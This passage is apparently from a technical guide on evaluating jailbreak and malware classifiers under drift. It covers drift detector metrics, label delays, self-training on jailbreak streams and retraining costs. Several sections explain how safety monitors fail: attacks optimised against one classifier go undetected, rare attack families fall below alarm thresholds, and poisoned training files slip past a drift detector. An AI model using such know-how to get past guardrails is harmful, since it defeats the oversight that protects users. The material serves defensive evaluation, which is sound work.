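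Early estimates are imprecise because they rest on few attacks. In week 7, the filter caught 20 of the 50 new attacks, which gives an interval of about 28% to 54% for the catch rate. After that week, developers could be sure that the new family got through far more often than the old ones, but the share the filter missed could have been anywhere from just under half to nearly three quarters. Three weeks of data narrow the interval for the catch rate to between 32.5% and 48.0%. As before, near-copies among the attacks would make both intervals too narrow.

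### How low, how long and at what cost

The detection rate before update is the share of attacks from a new family that the classifier flags before it has trained on any of them. For the prompt filter, it is 40%. This rate describes the classifier alone, whereas the number of attacks missed also depends on how quickly the operator reacts. If the developers had retrained after one week, the filter would have missed 31 attacks instead of 93, but its detection rate before update would still have been 40%. A report should include both. It can also give the number of misses caused by the change. At its old detection rate, the filter would have missed six attacks in those three weeks, so the change accounts for about 87 of the 93.

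The lowest period, here a week at 69%, shows how bad the failure was at its worst. But the lowest of many noisy results tends to look bad even when nothing has changed. A filter with a constant true detection rate of 98% misses five or more of 100 attacks in about 5% of weeks, and over twelve weeks it has a 47% chance of at least one such week. With 100 attacks in a week, 69% is far too low to be chance, but judging this requires the report to give the number of periods and the number of attacks in each.

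Detection delay is the time between the boundary and the monitor's alarm. Suppose the alarm came at the end of week 8, after a delay of two weeks in which the filter missed 62 attacks. The developers then needed another week to collect examples and retrain, and the filter missed 31 more. Reporting the two delays separately shows how much the operator could gain by shortening each one. In this example, a perfect monitor would have saved only two of the three weeks.

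Recovery time runs from the boundary until the detection rate returns to within a stated margin of its old level and stays there for a stated period. The margin has to allow for chance variation. A filter with a true rate of 98% scores below 98% in about a third of weeks, so developers who required 98% every week might wait a long time to declare a recovery. A more workable rule is to require at least 95% for three consecutive weeks, which such a filter would achieve about 95% of the time. Under this rule, the prompt filter recovered at the start of week 10, so its recovery time was three weeks, although the developers could confirm this only at the end of week 12. If a test ends before the classifier recovers, the report should still include the case and give the recovery time as, for example, "more than three weeks".

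### How to score a drift detector

The alarm in this example came from a drift detector, a program that monitors a stream and signals when its distribution seems to have changed. Some detectors track a classifier's error rate, which requires labels, while others track its inputs or scores and need no labels. To evaluate a detector, researchers run it on a stream with known boundaries and compare its alarms with those boundaries.

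In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* by Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), a drift is an interval that starts at d_s and ends at d_e. The two are equal if the change is sudden. An alarm counts as true if it falls between

d_s − δ_pre and d_e + δ_max,

where δ_pre allows for early warning signs and δ_max is the longest acceptable delay. Any other alarm is false, and a drift without an alarm in its window counts as missed. When researchers create the drift themselves, nothing can announce it beforehand, so δ_pre should be 0.

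Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, collects eight measures from earlier work, two of which, D1 and D2, need no acceptance window. The table applies several measures from both papers to a monitor that raised alarms at the end of weeks 3 and 8. The acceptable delay is three weeks.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of alarms that are true | 1 of 2 |
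| Episode recall | share of drifts with at least one true alarm | 1 of 1 |
| Normalized detection time | delay from the start of the drift, divided by δ_max | 2/3 |
| False alarm rate | false alarms per unit of time | 1 in 12 weeks |
| D1 | average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift | 2.5 weeks |
| D2 | average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm | 2 weeks |

No single measure is enough to evaluate a drift detector. Episode recall counts several alarms for the same drift as one detection, so repeated alarms don't raise the score. Detection time leaves out missed drifts, so a detector that finds only the easiest changes can look fast. For gradual drift, the normalized time can also exceed 1, because time is measured from d_s but detections count until δ_max after d_e. A stream has countless moments at which no drift occurs, so there is no ordinary false positive rate,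 and researchers use false alarms per unit of time instead.

Metric names also vary between papers. Komorniczak defines the false alarm rate as the inverse of the average time between false alarms. This requires at least two false alarms, so the rate would be undefined for the monitor in the table.

*Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2022) separates whether drift occurred from when it occurred. For timing, it uses "precision" in a different sense, to mean one minus the share of examples between the true and estimated boundaries. If a detector placed the prompt filter's boundary at the start of week 8, a twelfth of the prompts would fall between the two, giving a precision of 91.7%.

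They also show that some common detectors can miss drift no matter how much data they have. Detectors that check each feature separately can't detect a change in how features combine. For instance, prompts that mention passwords and prompts with attached files might each stay as common as before, while prompts with both become much more common. Detectors that look only at the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, can miss a change in the other directions.

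### What a detector benchmark found

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through. The four kinds of change were making one class rarer, giving one class a different label, rearranging the input features, and removing examples with high values of one feature. Each change was either sudden or gradual, and they ran 50 trials for each combination of dataset and kind of change. They tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, a leave-one-dataset-out design like Fomin's.

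SEED and STEPD, two detectors that monitor the classifier's errors, performed most consistently, but their scores were modest. SEED's average F1 for sudden changes was 0.61 when the features were rearranged, 0.37 when a class changed its label, 0.30 when a class became rarer and 0.24 when examples disappeared. Gradual changes were generally harder to detect.

High recall can be misleading. A detector called GMA had recall between 0.97 and 1.0 for every kind of change, but its precision was only 0.05 to 0.08. More than nine in ten of its alarms were false, so an operator who retrained after each one would waste most of that work.

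A good average across kinds of drift can hide complete failure on one of them. ABCD(X), a drift detector that uses only the input features, had an F1 of 0.98 when the features were suddenly rearranged and 0 when a class changed its label. It missed the label change because the inputs looked the same afterward. A prompt filter's operator who relied on such a detector would have the same problem if a new policy banned previously allowed requests.

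The benchmark makes detection easier than it would be in a live service. The error-based detectors received each label immediately, and shuffling removed the daily and weekly patterns that can trigger false alarms. Each trial also contained only one drift.

### Why classification accuracy is a poor proxy

Most real streams have no known boundaries, so researchers often evaluate a detector indirectly, by rebuilding a classifier after every alarm and treating the classifier's accuracy as the detector's score. Komorniczak tested this practice with an artificial detector that raised alarms at random. One experiment used five types of classifier on 500 synthetic streams, each with 3 to 25 sudden drifts.

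Accuracy correlated most strongly with missed drifts, and the classifier did better when the random detector missed fewer of them. Accuracy also had weaker positive correlations with the false alarm rate and with D1, the distance from alarms to the nearest drift. A good detector keeps both low, so a researcher who selected detectors by accuracy could end up choosing ones with more false alarms.

The likely reason is that a false alarm still gives the classifier fresh training data. Žliobaitė's random restarts on the Electricity dataset were an extreme case. When drift is gradual, even repeated alarms for the same change can help, because each one triggers another update during the transition. Accuracy does not account for the labels, computing time and staff those updates require.

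The correlation also depended on the data. Komorniczak compared seven synthetic stream generators. With two of them, Sine and AGRAWAL, drift barely affected the classifier, so its accuracy provided almost no information about the detector. The streams were all synthetic and the alarms were random, so the correlations might differ for real detectors. Even so, the experiments show that high accuracy does not prove that a detector found the changes.

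### A monitor for deployed safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested drift detection on four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two smaller models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, that Leong had fine-tuned for the task. The drift monitor needs no labels because it uses only the classifier's scores.

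It compares the latest w scores with a fixed reference sample by means of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D_w = largest value over x of |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|.

F_w(x) is the share of recent prompts that score x or less, and F_ref(x) is the corresponding share of the reference sample. If 60% of recent prompts score 0.1 or less, compared with 95% of the reference sample, the statistic is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. To set that threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without shift, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

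Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other collections, so the boundary was known exactly. These collections held paraphrased harmful requests, Singlish versions of harmful requests, long texts with harmful passages, real jailbreaks, and prompts with machine-optimised endings. Combining four classifiers, five collections, 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 test cells. Each cell also had a control stream with no change.

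A cell counted as a success only if the alarm came at or after the boundary and the control stream produced no alarm. Of the 800 cells, 694 met both conditions, or 86.8%, with a 95% interval from 84.2% to 88.9%. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so none of the 106 failures was a missed change. In 68 of them the alarm came before the boundary, and in 45 the control stream triggered one; seven cells failed both ways. Without the controls, Leong would have reported a success rate of 91.5%.

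The mean delay among successful cells was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. These averages conceal large differences between classifiers:

| Classifier | Mean delay on paraphrases | Mean delay on Singlish | Mean delay on optimised endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 prompts | 32.2 prompts | 36.5 prompts |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 prompts | 33.2 prompts | 25.3 prompts |
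| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 prompts | 93.9 prompts | 27.9 prompts |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 prompts | 83.3 prompts | 27.7 prompts |

An operator therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier will apply to another. Delays also grew when the change was gradual. In a small test with DeBERTa and paraphrases, the monitor took 94 prompts to detect the change when the new material phased in over 50 prompts, and 210 when it phased in over 200.

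Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the control streams produced an alarm, depending on the classifier. These rates may be too low, since the controls shared prompts with the streams that Leong used to set the thresholds. They also apply only to uniform benign traffic. When Leong tested the DeBERTa monitor on a mixture of benign prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

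### What the monitor does not detect

Leong acknowledges that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The prompts before the boundary were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so even a classifier that labelled every prompt correctly would produce a large change in scores and trigger an alarm.

One of the collections shows that a monitor can raise alarms when the text is harmless. The test program cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts and left only harmless material. The monitor still raised alarms because the scores for that material differed from the scores for the reference prompts.

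The opposite failure is more dangerous. A monitor based on one classifier's scores is weakest against the attacks that the classifier most confidently mistakes for harmless prompts, because their scores look like those of benign traffic. Leong tested this with 22 prompts optimised to fool DeBERTa, and the monitor on DeBERTa's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The test is small, and the 1,000-character limit cut off the optimised endings of four prompts. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, but its monitor detected them in only 14 of 40 runs, so they were hard to detect partly because there were so few.

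Another problem for the prompt filter is that attacks are rare. In Leong's main tests, every prompt after the boundary came from the new collection. In a simulation with DeBERTa-like scores, new material had to make up at least 20% of traffic for the KS monitor to detect it 80% of the time. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts. Its false alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, because it was close to 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

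The new attack family makes up 0.05% of the prompt filter's traffic, so it can move the true KS distance by at most 0.0005. The alarm thresholds in two of Leong's DeBERTa tests were 0.187 and 0.292, so a monitor on all traffic would have almost no chance of detecting the new family. A monitor on confirmed attacks alone might detect it, since it makes up half of those attacks, but only after they had been labeled.

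The study has a single author, and its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous version, some of which withdraw earlier results. Leong reran all 800 cells after fixing two errors in the detector code, and the success rate rose only from 86.6% to 86.8%.

### An automatic response that failed

Leong also tested conformal prediction as a way to respond to an alarm without waiting for new labels. This method gives each prompt a set of possible labels instead of one. Developers use labelled calibration examples to choose a cut-off so that the set includes the true label 90% of the time. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system abstains, and a person could then review the prompt.

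The 90% guarantee fails when the distribution changes. The standard correction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. The weight for an example x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Leong estimated this ratio by training a logistic regression model to distinguish old prompts from new ones using each classifier's internal representation of them. The weights could range from 0.1 to 10.

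For three of the four classifiers, the correction did almost nothing. Their representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and with only a few hundred examples the regression separated old from new perfectly. Every calibration example was therefore scored as completely unlike the new traffic and given the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting. On paraphrases, Llama Guard's sets included the true label 89% of the time before the shift and 17.5% after it, and reweighting raised this only to 19%. For DeBERTa, the fourth classifier, the rate fell from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%.

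The failure is easy to overlook because a common diagnostic looks healthy. The effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

is highest when all weights are equal, and developers usually worry when it is low. Here it was 300, the full number of calibration examples, because the reweighting had failed.

Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions restored much of the coverage on real jailbreaks, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure the recovery on the other collections. The test was harsh because all the calibration examples were harmless and all the later ones were harmful, a change in labels that the method isn't designed to correct. An operator should therefore use labelled prompts from after the boundary to check that an automatic correction has worked.

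### Whether the boundary is real

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that drift detection is ill-posed. A detector usually compares two parts of a window, so its result depends on where the window lies and where it is split. To choose the right split, researchers would need to know when the change occurred, which is what they are trying to find out.

One of their examples is a stream of numbers whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10. A detector that splits the stream in the middle finds a difference of about 5 between the means of the two halves, although the means at the start and end differ by 10. A split near one end represents that end accurately but the other end poorly.

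The prompt filter's record shows the same effect. Each row of the table compares the two halves of a six-week window.

| Window | Detection rate, first half | Detection rate, second half | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 2–7 | 98% | 88.3% | −9.7 points |
| Weeks 3–8 | 98% | 78.7% | −19.3 points |
| Weeks 4–9 | 98% | 69% | −29 points |
| Weeks 5–10 | 88.3% | 78.7% | −9.7 points |
| Weeks 6–11 | 78.7% | 88.3% | +9.7 points |
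| Weeks 7–12 | 69% | 98% | +29 points |

Only the window for weeks 4 to 9 shows the full drop. The last two show an improvement.

Gower-Winter and colleagues add that real streams rarely come with a record of when they changed, so nobody can check most alarms. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't show that the alarm was correct, as Komorniczak's experiments illustrate. When Gower-Winter and colleagues tested 11 data streams, random forests retrained at fixed intervals often did as well as or better than methods that respond to drift. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of detection, because the forests were also stronger classifiers than the simple models paired with most of the detectors. Gower-Winter and colleagues say their results don't make detection pointless, and they want researchers to study where and how a stream changes, as well as when.

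The objection is strongest when the detector sets the boundary, because a report that performance fell "after the drift" may then only describe how someone divided the data. The objection is weaker when an outside event sets it, such as the first prompt of a new attack family, whose timestamp stays the same whatever window the developers use. Analysts can still disagree about which prompts belong to the family, so the report should explain how they decided.

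Tests with a known onset, such as those of Leong and of Cerqueira and colleagues, avoid the problem of verification because the researchers create the change themselves. These tests show whether and how quickly a detector can find that kind of change, but not whether a particular alarm in live traffic was correct. A constructed change may also be much larger or cleaner than a real one.

Developers should also repeat the analysis with several window sizes and starting points. If a drop appears in two-week, four-week and six-week windows that start on different dates, it is unlikely to result from the choice of one particular window. If it appears in only one of them, developers should report that.

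### Gradual boundaries

If a new attack method spreads over several weeks, no single date marks the boundary. The report can then give an interval, from the first confirmed attack to when the method's share of attacks stops rising by more than a stated amount. As with a sudden boundary, the developers should choose the rule for setting the interval beforehand.

Suppose the new family had made up 10% of attacks in week 7, 30% in week 8 and 50% in week 9. The overall detection rate would have fallen from 92.2% to 80.6% and then to 69%, even though the filter would have caught 40% of the new family in all three weeks. The decline would have come only from attackers using the new family more often, but it would look as if the filter were slowly getting worse.

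The results for the transition should therefore show the new family's share of attacks in each week and separate detection rates for old and new attacks. They should also state the point from which delay is measured. An alarm at the end of week 9 would come three weeks after the transition began but might coincide with its end. The delay from the new family's first attack is more relevant to security, because the filter was already missing most of the family in week 7, when there were only ten such attacks.

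## Evaluating a classifier that is updated as it runs

The prompt filter recovered in week 10 only because its developers had collected examples of the new attacks, labelled them, retrained the filter and released a new version. Its users depend on that whole process, so evaluators who test one fixed version learn little about how well the service protects users. They can instead replay the process over past traffic, rerunning each update at the point in the traffic when it would have happened and using only the examples and labels that existed by then.

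### Replaying the updates

Three delays determine how soon a new attack can affect the filter's verdicts through retraining. The label delay d is the time between an example's arrival and the arrival of its true label. The retraining interval I is the time between training runs, and the release lag r is the time a new version needs for training, checks and rollout. An attack that arrives today can affect the verdicts after d + r days at the earliest and d + I + r days at the latest.

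Suppose labels take ten days to arrive, the developers retrain weekly and a release takes four days. A filter trained on the first attack of a new family then goes into use 14 to 21 days after that attack. The prompt filter misses 30 new-family attacks a week, so about 60 to 90 get through in that time. The three weeks in the running example are at the slow end of this range.

Prequential evaluation, in which the classifier classifies each example and may then learn from it, usually sets all three delays to zero. If the filter could learn the new family from ten labelled examples, and labels and updates were instant, it would catch four of the first ten and 98% of the rest, for a detection rate of 97% over weeks 7 to 12. The real filter caught 83.5% of attacks in those weeks. The classifier and the traffic are the same in both cases, so the delays that the test left out account for the entire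 13.5-point difference.

### Labels from the future

A time-ordered split can still let a classifier train on labels assigned after the test files appeared, because an old file can carry a recent label. To prevent this, both the training files and their labels must predate the test files, a requirement that Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) call temporal label consistency in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*.

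The study covered 1.1 million programs that people submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus engines on each file. Each week, the researchers trained a new model and tested it on the following week's files. When trained on the labels available at the time, the system detected 72% of malware at a 0.5% false positive rate. Training it on labels collected months later raised the measured rate to 91%.

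The difference arises because antivirus engines often miss new malware at first. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 66% of malware was detected within 24 hours, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. A model trained on day-old labels therefore learns that many malicious files are harmless. Later labels correct those mistakes, but a deployed system could not have used the later labels when it was trained. For scoring, however, evaluators should use the most mature labels they can get.

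The delay can be much longer than a month. Ceschin and colleagues report that malware researchers recommend waiting anywhere from ten days to more than two years before relying on VirusTotal's labels.

Late labels also delay any drift detector that tracks a classifier's errors. One experiment in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) used a stream of 100,000 synthetic examples with several changes. When labels arrived 10,000 examples late, the alarms also came about 10,000 examples late.

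Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, measured what such delays cost users. They replayed a well-known set of Android apps in 250 batches of 500 and retrained the classifier whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. Their measure, exposure, counts a missed malicious app again in every period until the classifier detects it:

exposure = sum over periods t and samples s of FN(s, t),

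where FN(s, t) is 1 if sample s is still undetected in period t and 0 otherwise. This suits malware, which can stay on a device for months. A jailbreak does its harm when the chatbot answers, so for a prompt filter a simple count of misses is usually enough.

When labels arrived immediately, retraining roughly halved exposure. With one of the two drift detectors tested, delaying labels by 81 batches, about a third of the stream, raised exposure by 50%, and longer delays eliminated the benefit of retraining. With the other detector, the benefit disappeared after a delay of 61 batches. The experiment assumes that a retrained model is ready at once, so a real release lag would increase exposure further.

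### Spending a labelling budget

Few operators can label everything, and the choice of what to label matters as much as the amount. In week 7, the prompt filter flags 1,068 prompts, 20 of them from the new family, and passes 98,932 others, including 31 attacks. Reviewers who read unflagged prompts at random would need to read about 3,200 to find one missed attack. If they read 80 flagged prompts a day instead, they would see about ten new-family attacks in a week. This works only because the filter already catches some of the family; otherwise, the flagged prompts would contain no examples to learn from.

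Miller and colleagues found that reviewing a small number of files a day improved detection considerably. Ten reviews a day raised it from 72% to 77%, and 80 raised it to 89%. They chose files that neither the antivirus engines nor the current model had confidently identified as malware. With the same number of reviews, this beat uncertainty sampling, the usual method of reviewing the least certain cases, by 17 points. The researchers simulated the reviewers by using the results of scans made at least eight months later. When they added errors, so that reviewers recognised 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of harmless files as malware, detection with 80 reviews a day fell to 82%.

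Kan and colleagues compared several update strategies on their Android apps, training on apps from 2014 and testing on those from the next four years. For active learning, they used uncertainty sampling to choose a share of each month's apps to label. Full retraining used every app. With rejection, the classifier was never updated, but it set aside its least reliable verdicts for someone to check. Each strategy's score is the area under time of F1 over the 48 months.

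| Strategy | Apps labelled | Apps set aside (Drebin / DeepDrebin) | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| Active learning, 1% | 1,993 | 0 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 0 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| Active learning, 10% | 20,127 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Full monthly retraining | 201,490 | 0 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
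| Rejection | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.537 | 0.613 |

Labelling 1% of the apps achieved nearly half the gain of labelling all of them. Full retraining needed about 138 labels a day, but Kan and colleagues, citing earlier work, put an average company's capacity at 80. Their dataset is also only a small sample of the apps in circulation. The labelling count for rejection leaves out the work of checking the 15% to 17% of apps that it set aside.

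The ranking also depends on test length. Over the first 24 months, DeepDrebin scored 0.779 with rejection and 0.775 with active learning at 25%. Over 48 months, rejection was far behind active learning. Setting aside doubtful cases can hide a classifier's ageing for a while, but it doesn't update the classifier.

Kan and colleagues used mature antivirus labels throughout, so the updated classifiers learned each month from labels that might not have existed yet. The table therefore probably overstates what updating would have achieved, while the row without updates is less affected.

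Labelling more of the data eventually stops improving a detector. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malware detector's area under time for unseen malware rose from 0.888 with 5% of the data labelled to 0.915 with 20%, but was 0.912 with 30%.

Some systems combine rejection with updating. Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin (2026), in *A Reliable Stream Learning Model for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, have experts label the network events that the classifier rejects, then train on them perhaps a month later. They report that the system can run for up to three months without an update or significant loss. But a system that labels only doubtful cases will not correct the classifier's errors on attacks it confidently accepts, such as those Biswas found among prompt injections.

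### Ten months of jailbreaks

A classifier can also label its own training data, which is free and immediate. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to detect jailbreaks, using human labels from the first month. Without further training, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

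They compared it with two detectors that they retrained every week on all the data so far. One received the true label of every prompt. The other used self-training, in which each week's version labelled that week's prompts and the next version was trained on those labels as if they were correct.

| Detector | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
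| Frozen after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a 0.1% false positive rate, self-training cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with no human labels after the first month. It did as well as labelling every prompt by hand, which Piet and colleagues consider infeasible.

The stream is partly artificial. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues drew ten templates a day from a set of 76 and paired each draw with a different harmful request. On average, half the draws were weighted towards templates with many votes and half towards those gaining votes quickly. Two templates were never drawn, and the other 74 appear about 40 times each on average.

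This affects both the difficulty of the test and its precision. Votes accumulate, so popular old prompts stay in the stream for months, and drift may be slower than in real traffic. Because many of the jailbreaks are near-copies, the 3,900 in the dataset provide much less evidence than 3,900 independent attacks would. A false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to at most 20 benign prompts in the whole dataset.

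### When self-labelling works

Self-training works if each new version of an attack still resembles the previous one. The current classifier then labels most of the new attacks correctly, the next classifier learns from them, and its boundary moves along with the attacks. *ADAPT* (2025), which applies self-training to malware, cites earlier work that formally bounds the method's error when the distribution changes gradually.

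Training a classifier on its own labels stops working when attacks change suddenly. In week 7, the prompt filter would label 20 of the 50 new attacks correctly and add the other 30 to its training data as benign, so most of what it learned about the new family would be wrong. If the attacks had changed in small steps and the filter had caught 96% of them at each step, 48 of the 50 labels would have been right.

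Piet and colleagues found other conditions under which self-training does worse than leaving the detector frozen. When they started from one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the frozen detector's 98.0%. A detector retrained on true labels caught 99.8%. Self-training less often lowered the detection rate further, to 96.7% with monthly retraining and 96.3% with retraining every two months.

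Detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8% when the classifier used only the half of the data it was least sure of, to save computing time. A smaller model, TinyLlama, reached 99.7% with true labels but only 94.6% with its own labels, compared with 93.5% when frozen. Piet and colleagues ran each variant only once, so differences of a percentage point or less may be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't test self-training when attacks are rare, because jailbreaks make up about 17% of the dataset. Most of the prompt filter's flags are false alarms, so self-training would add mostly harmless prompts to its attack class. Even at a 0.1% false positive rate, about half of the new examples in that class would be harmless. An operator would need to set a much stricter threshold for self-labeling than for blocking, or have a person check the flagged prompts.

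Botacin and Gomes had a second classifier provide temporary labels until the true ones arrived. When reviewers could handle only 10 of every 500 apps, the temporary labels reduced exposure from 172% to 143% of its level with unlimited, immediate labels. When reviewers could handle 300, the temporary labels raised exposure from 104% to 124%. The exact percentages are doubtful because another table in the paper implies much higher exposure at the same limit of 300, but a classifier's guesses are still most useful when true labels are very scarce.

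### A monitor for novel attacks

Piet and colleagues also built an active monitor to find jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones. It examines a prompt only after the chatbot has given a harmful answer to it. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, and the monitor then applies the same jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm. If the chatbot's answers cover at least five types, the monitor classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

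At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor detected 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The paper's introduction once gives the monitor's true positive rate as 4.1%, but the abstract and results show that this is the miss rate.

The monitor did better on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the training data:

| Attack | Prompts | Caught by the self-trained detector | Caught by the active monitor |
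|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 9% | 40% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 12% | 59% |

These prompts combine 50 harmful requests with only 32 AutoDAN and 24 GCG endings, so the percentages are less precise than the totals suggest. Even so, the self-trained detector's 9% and 12% are far below its 99.7% on the main stream.

The monitor complements the detector but can't replace it, because it acts only after the harm is done. It can shorten the next failure by giving analysts examples for retraining. Piet and colleagues advise against training directly on its outputs because some are false positives.

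They also cover only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote for use with any harmful request, and they assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design jailbreaks to evade it. Their results therefore show how well updating works when attacks change for reasons other than evading the detector.

### How quickly filters can change

More recent systems try to shorten the update itself. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that learns from jailbreaks unlike its training data. The model reached its best detection rate for a new attack after 2 to 38 update steps, with a median of 2. The researchers also tested it on familiar prompts after each step to see what it had forgotten. However, the number of steps does not show how long an update takes, and it leaves out the time needed to discover an attack and confirm what it is.

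Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report update times for a commercial guardrail from the security company Sangfor. People confirm a gap in the guardrail and collect at least 30 examples. Software agents then write about 4,000 training examples, check them, concentrate the training set on the deployed model's errors, and retrain the model. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over.

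Those are the developers' own figures, and an update round begins only after people have confirmed the failure. The time before that can be longer than the update itself. The prompt filter misses 30 new-family attacks a week, so 30 missed examples would take a week to accumulate, and someone would still have to find them. A one-day update would then shorten the three-week failure to a little over a week at best.

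*GuardrailAgent* searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and research at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. To replay such a system fairly on past data, evaluators have to rebuild its knowledge base as it stood on each date. If they test the system on last year's attacks with this year's knowledge base, the knowledge base may already contain those attacks.

### Manipulated training data

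Updating also gives attackers a way to influence the classifier, because they produce some of the data it later trains on. Ceschin and colleagues warn that a model that learns from its own predictions may be open to poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Piet and colleagues found no harmful build-up of errors in their main experiment, but it did not include attackers trying to cause one.

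Correct labels do not fully protect a retrained classifier from poisoning. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot studied a malware classifier that works with a drift detector. The detector picks the 500 most unusual files for people to inspect, and the most unusual files also go into the next training set. The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and contributed only harmless, correctly labelled files. These files were altered so that the retrained classifier would later accept malware with the same alteration. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier accepted the malware and the drift detector left it out of the 500.

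Adding more manipulated files sometimes made the attack less successful. When the training set contained many of them, the drift detector learned to treat the alteration as unusual, and more of the malware went to human reviewers. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this, so evaluators should attack the whole update process. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because every file added in retraining came from the attacker. In live traffic, the attacker's files would be mixed with many others.

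To test for manipulation, developers can run a replay in which a stated share of the new training examples comes from an attacker, then compare the results with a clean run. Before releasing each version, they should also test it on a trusted set of old attacks and benign inputs kept out of the training data. This second test can reveal general damage to the classifier, but it may miss a weakness that appears only on inputs altered in a particular way.

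### What to report

A score for an updated classifier is hard to interpret without the score of the same classifier left frozen. If both do well, the stream may simply have been easy. In JailbreaksOverTime, the frozen detector still caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at 1% false positives, so updating could add at most two points. The report should therefore give both results on the same stream and the cost of the difference. For the prompt filter in weeks 7 to 12, the comparison looks like this:

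| Process | Attacks caught | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen filter | 414 of 600 (69%) | 186 |
| Filter retrained at the start of week 10 | 501 of 600 (83.5%) | 99 |
| Instant labels and updates | 582 of 600 (97%) | 18 |

The last row is an upper limit and should be described as one. With the update, the filter caught 87 more attacks by the end of week 12. If reviewers labelled 80 prompts a day during the three weeks before the update, it required 1,680 labels, or about 19 for each additional attack caught, plus one training run and one release. The ratio would improve for as long as attackers kept using the new family, so evaluators should state the period it covers.

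Evaluators should also count the inputs that the classifier set aside for review, and any increase in false positives or in misses of older attacks. Developers who claim that an update strategy is worth its complexity should compare it with plain retraining at fixed intervals, using the same number of labels. Evaluators should report the label delay, the retraining interval and the release lag, and repeat the replay with longer delays, because an operator who waits a month for labels can't expect the same result as a test in which labels arrived in a day.

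## Why robustness claims need attacks built against the classifier

A replay with realistic delays still uses recorded attacks. The people who sent them were trying to get past the defence in place at the time, or had no particular defence in mind. Real attackers change their methods when developers change a filter, but the recorded attacks stay the same.

Suppose the prompt filter's developers replay weeks 7 to 12 with an improved version, and it catches 98% of attacks throughout, including the new family. That is a fair estimate of how it would have handled those attacks. But if it had been running in week 7, attackers would have had little reason to keep using a method it blocked. The jailbreak stream Piet and colleagues built has the same limitation.

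A claim that a filter is robust is a claim about how it performs against attackers who respond to it. To test that claim, evaluators need adaptive attacks, which they design or optimise against that specific filter.

### Averages and best choices

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks written without access to the defence. A classifier's detection rate on this set is an average over past attacks, but an attacker needs only one attack that works.

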